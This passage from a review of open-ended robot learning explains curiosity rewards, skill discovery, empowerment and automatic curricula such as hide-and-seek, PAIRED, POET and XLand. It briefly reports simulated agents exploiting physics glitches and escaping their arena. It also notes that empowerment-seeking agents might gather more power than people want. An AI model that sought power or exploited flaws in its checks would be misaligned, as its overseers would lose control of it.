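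The team supplied the touch sensor and set the weights by hand, and has not yet tried the method on a physical robot. Iten and colleagues also note that seeking contact does not help keep forces at safe levels. For similar reasons, *PlayPolicy* (2026) replaces curiosity with learning from human play for delicate manipulation.

### Asking a model what looks interesting

Sancaktar and colleagues' solution was to borrow people's sense of what is interesting. They used GPT-4 as a vision-language model, meaning a model that has learned from images and text and can answer questions about pictures. Their method has three steps:

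1. The arm explores for a million steps with ordinary curiosity.
2. GPT-4 looks at pairs of images from this exploration and picks the more interesting one. A smaller network learns to score images in line with these choices.
3. The arm explores again with a reward that combines this score with disagreement between its world models. The score counts for more until the arm reaches an interesting situation, and then disagreement counts for more.

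The score rose when the arm opened the drawer or pushed blocks. Over a million steps of exploration, the arm interacted with most of the objects more often than it did under two standard curiosity methods, averaged over three runs. The method worked about as well when GPT-4 wrote its own description of the desk as when the researchers provided one.

The interestingness score was not enough by itself. In a dungeon game, an agent rewarded only for interestingness fetched a key, then stayed near the locked chest without opening it. Standing there with the key already scored highly, and opening the chest would have ended the episode. Adding the reward for disagreement led the agent to try opening the chest.

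*Imagine, Verify, Execute* (Lee, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model instead of a curiosity reward to choose what a robot tries. The model describes the objects on a table and their arrangement, looks up similar arrangements from the robot's past, and proposes a new one, such as a cup on a tray. It then checks whether the plan is physically possible before the robot carries it out.

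The team tested the system in simulation and on a real arm. In simulation, its entropy, a measure of how widely and evenly the robot's experience is spread over different arrangements, was 4.1 to 7.8 times that of standard curiosity methods. The team then trained policies to copy the recorded movements and gave them pictures of new arrangements to produce. With five objects, policies succeeded 58.33% of the time when trained on the system's data, 50% when trained on data from people and 8.33% when trained on data from the better of two curiosity methods. These rates are all multiples of one twelfth, and if each policy had 12 attempts, the system's data led to one more success than the human data and six more than the curiosity data.

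People had written the tools for grasping and placing objects, so the robot did not learn to pick things up this way. The tools explain only part of the result, because the robot found fewer than half as many arrangements when it chose tools at random. Much of the rest is explained by the model's knowledge of what people do with objects, which came from human data.

### From exploration to skills

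Curiosity has also helped robots that already have a task reward. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) reports that without a curiosity bonus, the walking policy barely lifted the robot's feet, apparently because this avoided falls, even though the task reward included credit for lifting them. The bonus rewarded foot positions that were unfamiliar for the ground ahead, so the designers had chosen which kind of novelty to reward. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots without curiosity eventually handled new cases about as well as robots with it, but took much longer to reach that level.

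Other researchers judge curiosity rewards by the data they help collect. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a reward that included the world model's prediction error led a robot to gather images that improved its vision. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares intrinsic rewards by how well the resulting world models support later tasks, including locomotion and manipulation. On tasks that combined visual elements in new ways, the best reward took into account novelty both within the current attempt and across all of the agent's attempts.

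Broad experience is useful, but a skill has to be repeatable, and a curiosity reward does not reinforce skills the robot has already mastered. Once the robot can predict what happens when it opens a drawer, opening it earns no reward, so the policy may drift towards other behaviour. Intrinsic rewards can also fail to sustain exploration. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reviews such cases and proposes testing whether scarce resources would stop agents from settling into one habit. To train repeatable skills, researchers have tried rewarding behaviours that an observer can tell apart, or using learning progress to choose which task to practise.

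After the robot had explored by touch, Iten and colleagues stopped collecting data and scored each recorded step with a reward for lifting the object to a target location. They then trained pick-and-place policies on the recordings alone. Some of these policies did better than one that had practised the task directly with the same kind of reward, probably because curiosity had led the robot to grasp the object far more often. However, the researchers still chose which skill the robot would learn.

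## Does rewarding variety or control teach a robot distinct skills?

Skill discovery methods give a robot's policy a label as an extra input and reward it for behaving in a recognisably different way under each label. Unlike a curiosity reward, this reward doesn't fade once the robot has mastered a skill, because its behaviour under each label must remain recognisable. A related objective, empowerment, rewards a robot for being in situations from which it could bring about many different outcomes.

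Both rules are general objectives because neither specifies a task. But two behaviours can differ in countless ways, most of them useless, and much of the research since 2018 has been about which differences to reward.

### Guessing the label

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known method in *Diversity Is All You Need*, which researchers shorten to DIAYN. It trains a policy and a classifier together:

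1. At the start of an attempt, the program draws a skill label z at random, say a number from 1 to 8.
2. The policy acts for the whole attempt with z as an extra input.
3. At each step, the classifier looks at the robot's state s and gives each label a probability, q(z|s).
4. The policy earns more reward the higher the probability of the true label.
5. Training improves the classifier's guesses and the policy's reward, and the cycle repeats.

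The reward is

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the chance of drawing that label in the first place. With eight equally likely labels, p(z) is 1/8. Logarithms to base 2 give the reward in bits. If the classifier has no idea and gives every label 1/8, the reward is −3 + 3 = 0. If it gives the true label a probability of 1/2, the reward is 2. If it is certain and right, the reward is 3, the most the policy can earn. A misleading state that lowers the true label to 1/16 costs the policy 1.

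On average, this reward is at most the mutual information between labels and states, which is the number of bits that seeing the robot's state tells you about its label. The full objective also includes a bonus for acting randomly:

H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the robot's state, and it is as high as possible because all labels are equally likely. H(Z|S) is the uncertainty after seeing the state, which training reduces. H(A|S,Z) is the randomness of the robot's actions under a given label. This last term is meant to push the skills apart, because if every skill is a little random, two skills that stay close together will stray into each other's states and the classifier will confuse them.

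The classifier receives states but not actions, because an action with no visible effect shouldn't count as a skill. An onlooker can't tell how hard a gripper squeezes a cup if the cup doesn't move. Eysenbach and colleagues also draw each label with equal probability throughout training. An earlier method learned how often to draw each label, and it increasingly drew those that already worked. The others got no training, and soon only a handful of skills remained.

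In simulation, a two-legged robot called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged robot called the ant learned to walk along many kinds of curve, but not in a straight line. In some standard tests, one of the skills happened to solve the task, but the researchers needed the task's own reward to identify it. When they trained the best skill further on that reward, it improved faster than a policy that started from scratch, though this comparison didn't count the practice used to discover the skills.

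### Eight ways to stand still

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference is enough to make two skills distinguishable. A four-legged robot could stand still under all eight labels but put its left front foot a centimetre further forward for each one. If the classifier can read the foot's position to within a few millimetres, it identifies the label every time and the robot earns the full 3 bits. Eight different gaits, which are much harder to learn, would also earn 3 bits. The bonus for randomness helps a little, since a foot that jitters by two centimetres would make the eight positions harder to tell apart. But the robot could then space them five centimetres apart and still not walk.

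In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with twelve joints, to perform 100 skills. In one version, a single classifier received all the measurements: speed, turning, tilt, joint angles and joint speeds. The reward rose faster than in any other version, yet most of the skills consisted of standing still in different poses. To measure variety, the team ran each skill for 20 seconds, divided the range of each speed, turning and tilt measurement into 50 intervals, and calculated the share of intervals the skills reached. The share was 22.2%, compared with 42.9% when the classifier received only speed and turning, so giving the classifier less information produced more variety.

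To solve this, the team divided the measurements among three classifiers, one for speed and turning, one for tilt and one for the joints, and averaged their rewards. A hundred poses with the body level would then earn 6.64 bits from the joint classifier and nothing from the other two, for an average of 2.21. To earn more, the robot has to tilt and move. Coverage rose to 58.7%, but this figure leaves out the joints, so it measures variety only in the features the team had singled out. The improvement came from a human judgment that speed and tilt should each count as much as all twelve joints together.

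### Rewarding distance

Another solution is to reward skills for ending up far apart. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, measure distance by travel time, meaning the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. A network φ turns each state, which can be a camera image, into a point on a map with a few dimensions. The label z is now a direction on this map, and the reward for going from s to s′ is the distance moved in that direction:

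r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Training stretches the map to make the reward as large as possible, but states one step apart can never be more than 1 apart on the map:

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

Two states that are n steps apart can therefore be at most n apart on the map. Over a whole attempt, the rewards add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, which depends only on where the robot started and finished. The robot can earn at most 1 for moving a foot by a centimetre if that takes one step, and up to 200 for crossing the room if that takes 200 steps. Since the map has few dimensions, training uses them for the differences between states that take the most steps to cross, which for a legged robot are usually differences in location.

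Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. METRA was the first to learn varied ways of moving a four-legged robot and a humanoid around using only small camera images. Methods that reward curiosity alone did reasonably well in a simulated kitchen but struggled even with a simulated ant, because they could keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere.

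The map also makes it easy to choose a skill. To get from s to a goal g, the robot uses the direction from φ(s) to φ(g) as the skill label. In five goal-reaching tests, this worked better than a leading method that trained a separate policy to reach goals.

The researchers still helped the robots notice the right differences. In the tests with legged robots and camera images, they coloured the floor so that the robots could see where they were. On a plain floor, images from different places would look much the same, so the robots would earn little reward for travelling. The researchers also chose how many dimensions or labels each robot had.

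Travel time can also be misleading. Breaking a glass takes a second, but mending it may be impossible. Distances on METRA's map are the same in both directions, so METRA has to use the shorter time, which puts a broken glass very close to a whole one.

### Motions that end where they began

METRA has trouble with repetitive motions because its total reward depends only on the start and the finish. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, give walking as an example. After a full stride, a robot's joints are back where they started. If its observations describe only its body, and not its location, φ(s_T) equals φ(s₀), so the stride earns a total of zero, the same as standing still. If the first half earns 10, for example, the second half earns −10.

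Adding the robot's location or a clock to its observations breaks the tie, but the map then separates states mainly by location or time. The policy is rewarded mostly for changes in those, and gains little from varying how it moves. This helps explain why METRA learns to travel in many directions more easily than it learns different gaits.

Rho and colleagues also tested DIAYN and METRA on a simulated humanoid whose policy controls 69 joint movements at once. Neither learned anything like ordinary human movement. Under METRA, the arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and at random. A body with so many joints can move in a vast number of distinguishable ways, and only a tiny fraction are useful.

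To fix this, they started from 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the humanoid practises, a network learns to give each recording its own direction. The humanoid then trains with the DIAYN reward. When its label points in a recording's direction, it earns the most reward by imitating that motion. When the label points between those directions, it learns variations. A single recording of a person sidestepping to the right was enough for it to learn to sidestep while turning by different amounts, and it learned to punch at many targets from punches at a fixed one.

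In a later test, the humanoid had to reach goals while moving backwards. If the goal was in front of it, it took a long detour to keep moving backwards. The recordings contained no backward turns, so the humanoid had discovered these for itself, although people had supplied the idea of moving backwards.

### Counting options

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can influence its own future from a given state. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, write it as

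E(s) = max I(s′; a₁…a_T | s),

where a₁…a_T is a sequence of T actions, s′ is the state that follows, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. In other words, empowerment is the largest number of bits that an agent could send to its own future sensors by choosing what to do.

Suppose a robot on a grid can stay put or move one square north, south, east or west. In the open, its five actions lead to five different positions, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three positions and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. With two moves, it can reach 13 positions from the open and 6 from the corner, which gives 3.70 and 2.58 bits. If the floor is so slippery that every action leads to a random square, its empowerment is zero.

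Rewarding empowerment avoids the simplest form of the noisy-television problem, because static that the robot can't influence adds nothing to its empowerment, however unpredictable the static is.

A robot rewarded for empowerment moves to where it has the most options. It leaves corners, and in a kitchen it might stand within reach of the drawers. Researchers have long expected such agents to gather resources and tools, which make more outcomes possible, and to stay alive, since a dead agent has no influence. The same incentive could lead a robot to gather more power than people want it to have.

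Empowerment depends on what counts as a state. For example, a robot in a corner of the grid might be able to stay, move to either of two squares, or flip a switch that controls a lamp. If the state includes the lamp, the robot has four possible outcomes and 2 bits of empowerment. If the state includes only the robot's position, flipping the switch leads to the same state as staying, and the robot has 1.58 bits, as before. Zhou and colleagues object to ordinary empowerment on these grounds. If someone outside the agent defines the states, the agent may learn to control only what that person chose to describe.

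### A policy that seeks options

Empowerment is easy to calculate on a small grid, but a robot with many joints has too many action sequences to compare. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate it through skill discovery. If a robot can perform eight perfectly distinguishable skills from a given spot, it has at least 3 bits of influence there. A DIAYN-style reward, averaged over labels, can therefore serve as a low estimate of empowerment.

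The method, called SEE, uses two policies. In the robot tests, a positioning policy controls the first 100 steps of each attempt. The system then draws a random label, and a skill policy takes over for the next 300 steps from wherever the robot is. A classifier guesses the label from the state at the handover and a later state, and the skill policy earns reward when the guess is good. The positioning policy earns reward equal to the skill policy's value function, averaged over eight random labels, so it learns to go where the robot can do the most distinguishable things.

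The handover was important. When the team trained the two policies separately, each from the usual starting point, the skill policy still learned something, but the positioning policy no longer reliably found good places, presumably because the skill policy had too little training anywhere else.

Ji and colleagues tested SEE in simulation and chose in each case which variables the empowerment estimate would count:

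| Test | Variables that count | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter, a survival game | 12 numbers describing the items it carries | To gather materials, make tools, and avoid or kill enemies |
| Ant, a four-legged robot in a walled arena with a ball | All 42 numbers, including joint angles | To walk to the middle, then spread out in different directions |
| AntSoccer, with the same robot and arena | The ball's two coordinates | To walk to the ball, then kick it in different directions |
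| BuilderBench, a gripper with three blocks | The blocks' nine coordinates | To move behind the blocks, then knock them in different directions |

The Ant and AntSoccer tests are especially useful to compare because they use the same robot body and algorithm. When the reward covered everything, the robot had no particular reason to use the ball. It played something like football only after people made the reward depend on the ball alone.

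The team compared SEE with two older methods, VIM and LatentGCE, which estimate how much influence an agent has when it commits to a sequence of actions in advance. A SEE skill can instead react to what happens along the way. In the Ant test, the robot barely moved with either older method. In AntSoccer, the robot trained with LatentGCE sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where it should be harder to control. In BuilderBench, agents trained with either method disturbed the blocks but didn't stay near them. Neither method had complete public code, so the team wrote its own versions.

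In Crafter, the agent completed 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per attempt after a billion steps. The best earlier agents that relied on intrinsic rewards completed about 5.5 with the same amount of training. Early in training, the agent walled itself in with plants and crafting tables, which protected it from enemies at night. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft more complex items.

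These results need qualifying because many achievements involve collecting or making things, so an agent that seeks control over its inventory is already working roughly towards them. The method also copied the game's state at the handover and tried out new skills from each copy. The billion steps exclude these trials, which nearly doubled the amount of simulation. A physical robot can't copy its surroundings in this way. The highest scores, above nine achievements, came from a variant whose reward no longer estimated empowerment.

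### Why some variables had to be left out

Ji and colleagues limited the Crafter estimate to the inventory because they did not want the agent to seek control over its health, hunger and thirst. Full control over health includes the ability to lower it, so the agent might learn getting hurt as one of its skills.

The robot tests carried the same risk as the eight foot positions. When measurements are continuous and free of noise, a robot can encode any number of labels in differences too small to see, and its empowerment can be infinite. The team therefore added random noise to the states before passing them to the classifier, to hide such small differences. The researchers also chose the amount of noise, which determines how large a difference must be to count.

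They also restricted the classifier to comparing two points on a learned map, much as METRA does. With a more flexible classifier, the robot in AntSoccer moved the ball to 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard version. In the Ant test, measured empowerment was higher with the flexible classifier, but the robot behaved worse. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that a robot is learning anything useful, as Cui and colleagues' motionless robots also showed.

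### Variety on real robots

A real robot can damage itself while trying varied behaviors. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a physical Unitree A1 with a method called URSA, using five hours of data from the robot and no simulator. They trained a world model on this data, and much of the policy's training used the model's predictions.

URSA uses a network to compress the robot's joint angles and torso height into two numbers. A skill is a target for the two numbers' averages over time. The system stores 4,096 targets. Whenever it encounters a new one, it discards whichever target lies closest to another, so the collection gradually spreads out. The policy then trains to reach the stored targets.

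URSA rewarded the policy for moving forward as well as for variety, with smaller penalties for drifting sideways and turning. The policy had to keep the robot's body upright within limits that the researchers had set by hand. So URSA learned many ways to walk forward, a goal the researchers had chosen in advance. People also had to bring the robot back whenever it left its practice area.

The team then disabled joints or whole legs to test whether this variety was useful. After each injury, the robot tried up to eight of its skills, using the results to decide which to try next. URSA did best in five of nine kinds of damage in simulation and three of five on the real robot, although the real tests covered only two training runs. When whole legs failed in simulation, it did worse than a method that keeps just eight skills, all nearly as good as the best one. Here too, the robot needed the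 reward for forward movement, which it used to tell which skill still worked.

Grillotti and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on which measurements go into the compressing network. If someone leaves out measurements of the rear leg joints, for example, the robot will probably learn less varied ways of using its rear legs. The right choice is hard to predict before training.

In *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025), the user divides the robot's state into parts, such as position, turning and body height, and picks a reward for each. METRA works well for position, which can keep growing, and DIAYN for quantities with natural limits. On the paper's measure of variety, METRA scored 9.8 for position and 0.2 for turning, while DIAYN scored 0.4 and 1.1. Using METRA for position and DIAYN for turning gave 8.8 and 1.0.

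A separate "style" reward encouraged the robot to stand in a stable posture. It reduced the share of steps in which the robot's thighs hit something they shouldn't have from about 4% to 0.03%. The skills learned in simulation worked on a real ANYmal-D, a larger four-legged robot, without further training. An operator could combine them, for example to make the robot turn while crouching.

To test whether the skills were useful, the team used a task reward to train another policy to choose among them in a simulated navigation task. This policy reached its goal in 80% of attempts, compared with 87% when it used a hand-tuned walking controller, though results varied widely in both cases. It succeeded in 30% with METRA's skills alone and 3% with DIAYN's alone. Most of the benefit came from matching the right kind of variety to each part of the state, which the user had to do.

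The method did much worse with objects. When the team added a half-metre box and rewarded variety in the box's position, the robot seldom learned to walk to the box first. When the robot did push the box, it often crashed into it. In another simulated test, the robot didn't learn to avoid obstacles.

Cui and colleagues also ran their skills on a real A1 robot. During training, they penalised collisions, high torques and jerky movements, and varied the friction and the robot's mass in simulation so that the skills would transfer.

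Rewarding variety can also be a temporary aid to learning a task. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025) added a METRA reward to a simple reward for moving forward, so that a simulated A1 would try different ways of getting past obstacles. During training, the system raised the weight on variety when variety seemed to help with the task and lowered it otherwise. The robot learned to leap over a 48-centimetre gap, climb onto a 25-centimetre platform and crawl through a 29-centimetre opening, and a real robot later leapt over a gap. Robots rewarded only for variety failed, and those rewarded only for the task did worse than those given both rewards.

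The researchers had told the system to vary height for climbing and crawling, and forward speed for leaping. The variety also shrank as the robot learned. In the leaping task, most of the skills turned into successful leaps, which is useful for crossing a gap but leaves the robot with fewer distinct skills. As a result, the share of randomly chosen skill labels that led to success rose from 43% early in training to 97% at the end.

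### How much of the variety is free?

These methods save work. Ji and colleagues named two coordinates of a ball and got kicks in many directions, without writing a reward for each kick or explaining how to kick. Learning produced the movements, but people decided which differences counted and how large they had to be. The objective alone could not have determined this, because trivial differences can maximize it as easily as useful ones.

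METRA comes closest to an automatic answer because it relies on travel time, which depends on how the world works rather than on a list of chosen features. But it still needs observations that show important differences. Zhou and colleagues, more radically, propose that an agent seek control over its own knowledge instead of its surroundings. An agent that learns melodies, for example, would keep a library of small musical programs and earn reward when it could change that library in many predictable ways. They illustrate the idea but do not test it, and in their example a person would still choose what form the programs take and how they can be changed.

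Choosing narrower features is not a complete solution either. If a designer rewards the drawer arm only for variety in how far the drawer is open, posing in mid-air no longer earns anything, and eight distinguishable skills require eight distinguishable openings. But until the arm happens to hook the handle and pull, the drawer stays shut under every label, so the classifier can do no better than chance and the reward is zero. This brings back the sparse reward that general objectives were meant to avoid. Ji and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in AntSoccer, where only the ball counted, and they started the robot most of the way to the ball.

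## How does the environment turn one objective into many skills?

A robot needs more skills to earn the same reward in a harder environment, as with the robot that had to keep its battery charged. Suppose an arm earns a reward of 1 whenever a cup reaches the table. If the cup is on an open shelf, the arm has to learn to reach and grasp. If the cup is in a drawer, the arm also has to learn to open drawers, and if the drawer is locked, it has to learn to use a key. If the arm never gets the drawer open, the designer can change the drawer instead of the reward.

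But locking the drawer also makes the reward even sparser. The arm does better if it starts with the shelf, then tries a half-open drawer, and tries the locked drawer last. Researchers call such an ordering a curriculum. It keeps the difficulty of the tasks or environments close to what the learner can manage. Writing a curriculum by hand for every skill would be nearly as much work as writing rewards, so much of the research is about raising the difficulty automatically, for example by giving the learner an opponent.

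### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The only other reward was a penalty for leaving the arena. Agents could move the arena's boxes and two ramps and lock them in place, but not its walls, and earned nothing for doing so. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

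The two teams went through six stages:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make a shelter.
3. After about 100 million games, the seekers pushed a ramp up to the shelter and jumped in.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them before building.
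5. After about 380 million games, the seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked all the boxes they weren't using before they built their shelter.

Whenever one team found a strategy that worked, the other could earn more reward by learning to counter it. As in AlphaZero's games of Go, the opponent improved along with the learner, so the difficulty rose without anyone adjusting it.

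The ride in the fifth stage was possible only because of a quirk in the simulation. Agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. They also saw hiders escape from the arena behind a shield of boxes, and both hiders and seekers exploit small errors in the simulated physics.

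The researchers then changed the environment but kept the same reward. With walls in random places, all six stages appeared, even with one agent on each team and a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, only four stages appeared with one to three agents on each team, and only two appeared with one agent on each team. The lone hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields, but did not build shelters.

In another version, hiders could also earn reward by eating food while they were hidden. The food kept reappearing at random places within a square in the middle of the arena. When the square was a fifth as wide as the arena, the hiders learned to build a fort around it. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The reward was the same, but a fort around the larger square was apparently too hard to discover.

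The skills proved difficult to use outside hide-and-seek, which would be a problem for a robot that needed them for other tasks. Baker and colleagues trained the agents further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that had never played the game. The experienced agents did slightly better on three tasks, such as locking a box and returning to the starting point. But on a task that involved building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though hiders had built shelters in the game.

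### A humanoid learns to play soccer

Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (September 2026) describes a similar experiment that ended on a real robot, though it is the company's own account and omits most details. Skild gave its model, S1, the single objective of scoring goals and had it play soccer in simulation against recent versions of itself. In the first few simulated months it could barely walk, but later it learned to stand up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. Skild says it wrote no rewards for these behaviours, which emerged because they helped the robot score. After more than 140 years of simulated play, the company ran the policy on a humanoid robot, which played against a person and another robot.

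S1 learned soccer from more than the score, however. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that S1 first practiced drills in kicking and in dribbling at different speeds and in different directions. Each drill had its own reward and a human movement to imitate. Before the drills, S1 had trained on videos of people and other human data.

The drills matter because scoring is a sparse reward. A humanoid that keeps falling over will hardly ever score, even against an opponent that also keeps falling over. People therefore supplied the basic skills, and competition appears to have supplied the tactics. It is hard to tell how much each contributed without a run that skips the drills. Humanoids Daily also notes that the announcement omits the number of parallel matches and the computing power, and shows no improvement on commercial tasks.

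Skild plans to extend the method to everyday work. But soccer has an opponent who benefits from the robot's failures and a score that a simulator can easily count, and a kitchen has neither. Without an opponent, a robot that unloads a dishwasher needs something else to make its practice harder as it improves.

### Finding mazes that are just hard enough

An algorithm can also design the environments. The simplest algorithm places obstacles at random, but random blocks rarely form anything like a maze. Another approach rewards the designing program whenever the learner fails, but this encourages the program to wall off the goal, and the learner gains nothing from trying to reach it.

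Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid both problems by looking for environments with high regret. Regret is the best return anyone could achieve in an environment minus the return the learner achieves there. If reaching the goal of a maze earns 1 and failing earns 0, three mazes might look like this:

| Maze | Best achievable return | Learner's return | Regret |
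|---|---|---|---|
| A wall surrounds the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The learner already solves it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It has a solution the learner hasn't found | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A program that earns reward for regret has no reason to build impossible mazes or easy ones. The difficulty is that nobody knows the best achievable return in a new maze. The method, called PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, which I will call the rival:

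1. The designing program places the learner's starting point, then the goal, then the walls one by one.
2. The learner and the rival each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program takes the rival's best return and subtracts the learner's average return. This is the estimated regret.
4. The designing program and the rival train to raise the estimate, and the learner trains to lower it.

Suppose the rival solves a maze once in four attempts and the learner never does. The estimated regret is 1 − 0 = 1. Once the learner solves it three times out of four, the estimate falls to 0.25, and the program can get a higher reward with a new maze.

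A bonus for speed also stops the program from making mazes too hard. If each step subtracts 0.005 from a reward of 1, a rival that needs 20 steps gets 0.9, while one that needs 100 steps gets 0.5. If the learner fails both mazes and gets nothing, the shorter maze produces more regret. The program therefore does best with the easiest maze that the learner can't yet solve. But if neither agent can solve a maze, its estimated regret is 0 even when a solution exists.

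Dennis and colleagues prove that if all the agents reach an equilibrium in which the program and the rival cannot do better together, the learner's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. That policy will also succeed wherever success is possible, provided that success and failure are clearly distinct and some policy can do this. However, training several agents against each other may never reach that equilibrium.

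PAIRED's learners did better than the alternatives on two difficult mazes designed by a person, but still failed most attempts. They solved the mazes in 40% and 18% of attempts, compared with 10% and 0% for learners whose training mazes came from a program rewarded when they failed. Learners that had trained on random blocks solved neither maze.

### Obstacle courses that grow harder

PAIRED trains one learner, while *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) keeps a collection of environments, each with its own policy. The environments are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker that moves in two dimensions. The reward function is the same on every course. The walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting and effort, and loses 100 if it falls.

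POET starts with flat ground and repeats a loop:

1. It picks courses that their walkers can nearly complete and makes altered copies, for example with wider gaps or higher stumps.
2. It tests a walker on each copy and discards those where the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to courses unlike those it already has.
3. It trains each walker on its own course.
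4. From time to time, it tries the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes the resident's place.

The team then took three difficult courses that POET had produced and solved, and trained new walkers on them directly with the same reward and learning algorithm. A score of 230 counted as success. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on the course with high stumps. These walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because standing still was safer than risking a fall. Besides a rich world and a suitable reward, the walkers therefore needed to train on easier courses first.

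The walkers may have needed practice on courses that didn't lead directly to the target. A simpler curriculum that made the ground steadily more like the target course also failed to match POET on its hardest courses. What a walker learned on one kind of course sometimes helped on another, in ways a person would have struggled to plan.

The researchers still decided what a course could contain. POET could change the stumps, gaps, steps and roughness within set limits, but it could not add anything else, such as a door. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original would need a redesign for each new domain.

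### Billions of tasks from a few parts

DeepMind's XLand covers far more tasks because it builds them by combining simple parts. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) defines a few relations, such as near, on, seeing and holding, and applies them to players, floors and coloured objects. A program joins these with "and", "or" and "not" to make goals, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step when its goal is true. Each task combines a goal with a randomly generated landscape and up to two other players, who have their own goals.

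Most random tasks are too easy or too hard, so the training system tests each one first. The agent and a policy that acts at random each attempt the task ten times. The system keeps the task if the random policy does badly and the agent usually beats it but rarely scores highly. In one comparison, removing this filter cut performance by about 65%.

The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, though this took only a single rewarded step in a two-minute game. More impressively, it sometimes coped with situations that could not occur in training. In one, it had to reach a high platform without a ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. The researchers note that the agent may have thrown objects out of a general habit when stuck, not to find a ramp.

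Two years later, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent on tasks where it helped to experiment. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), objects follow rules that change from task to task. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube might take their place. The agent often can't see the rules, but it gets several attempts and can remember the earlier ones. It learned to try combinations until one worked, then repeat it more quickly. On 30 hand-written tasks, its scores rose over repeated attempts about as fast as those of human players, though the players complained of lag.

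The choice of tasks mattered here too. Agents did better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with 200 million, especially agents with larger networks. Selecting tasks by estimated regret worked better than the 2021 filter, and both worked much better than random selection.

The agent failed a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, although people succeeded at it. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so the agent had had almost no reason to learn this skill. XLand's agents also pick things up with a simple command, so these results provide little evidence about whether a robot could learn to control its fingers in the same way.

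### Worlds that a neural network generates

People built XLand's parts by hand. A learned world simulator instead generates what the agent sees, frame by frame, in response to its actions. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025), a survey of such systems, reports that Genie 3 can turn a written description into a world to explore in real time, at 24 frames a second. *SIMA 2* (2025) gives a first, preliminary example of an agent improving through practice in worlds generated by Genie 3.

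In principle, this removes the limit on what an environment can contain. But Genie 3's worlds stay coherent for only minutes, and a robot that shuts a drawer needs to find the same forks inside when it comes back. Images also don't directly measure how hard a gripper is squeezing, and a robot needs that measurement for delicate work.

Other researchers train the generator to adjust the difficulty. *GenEnv* (2025) trains a task-producing simulator alongside a language-model agent so that the tasks stay at a suitable level. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, the agent's success rate was 54.5%, compared with 14.2% for the model it started from. The improvement reflects all of the extra training, not only the matched difficulty. The agent also chooses what to do without having to control any motors.

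For physical robots, *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), an open-source simulation platform unrelated to Genie 3, builds scenes from written instructions. The paper reports that data from these scenes can replace data from real robots under certain conditions.

### Worlds written by language models

A language model can also supply the tasks. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *RoboGen*, had GPT-4 produce most of what a simulated robot needs in order to practise:

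1. The system picks an object, such as a microwave, and GPT-4 suggests tasks. One was to put a bowl of soup inside, close the door and set the timer.
2. GPT-4 lists other objects that belong in the scene. The system looks for them in a library of more than 800,000 3D models, and a vision-language model rejects unsuitable ones.
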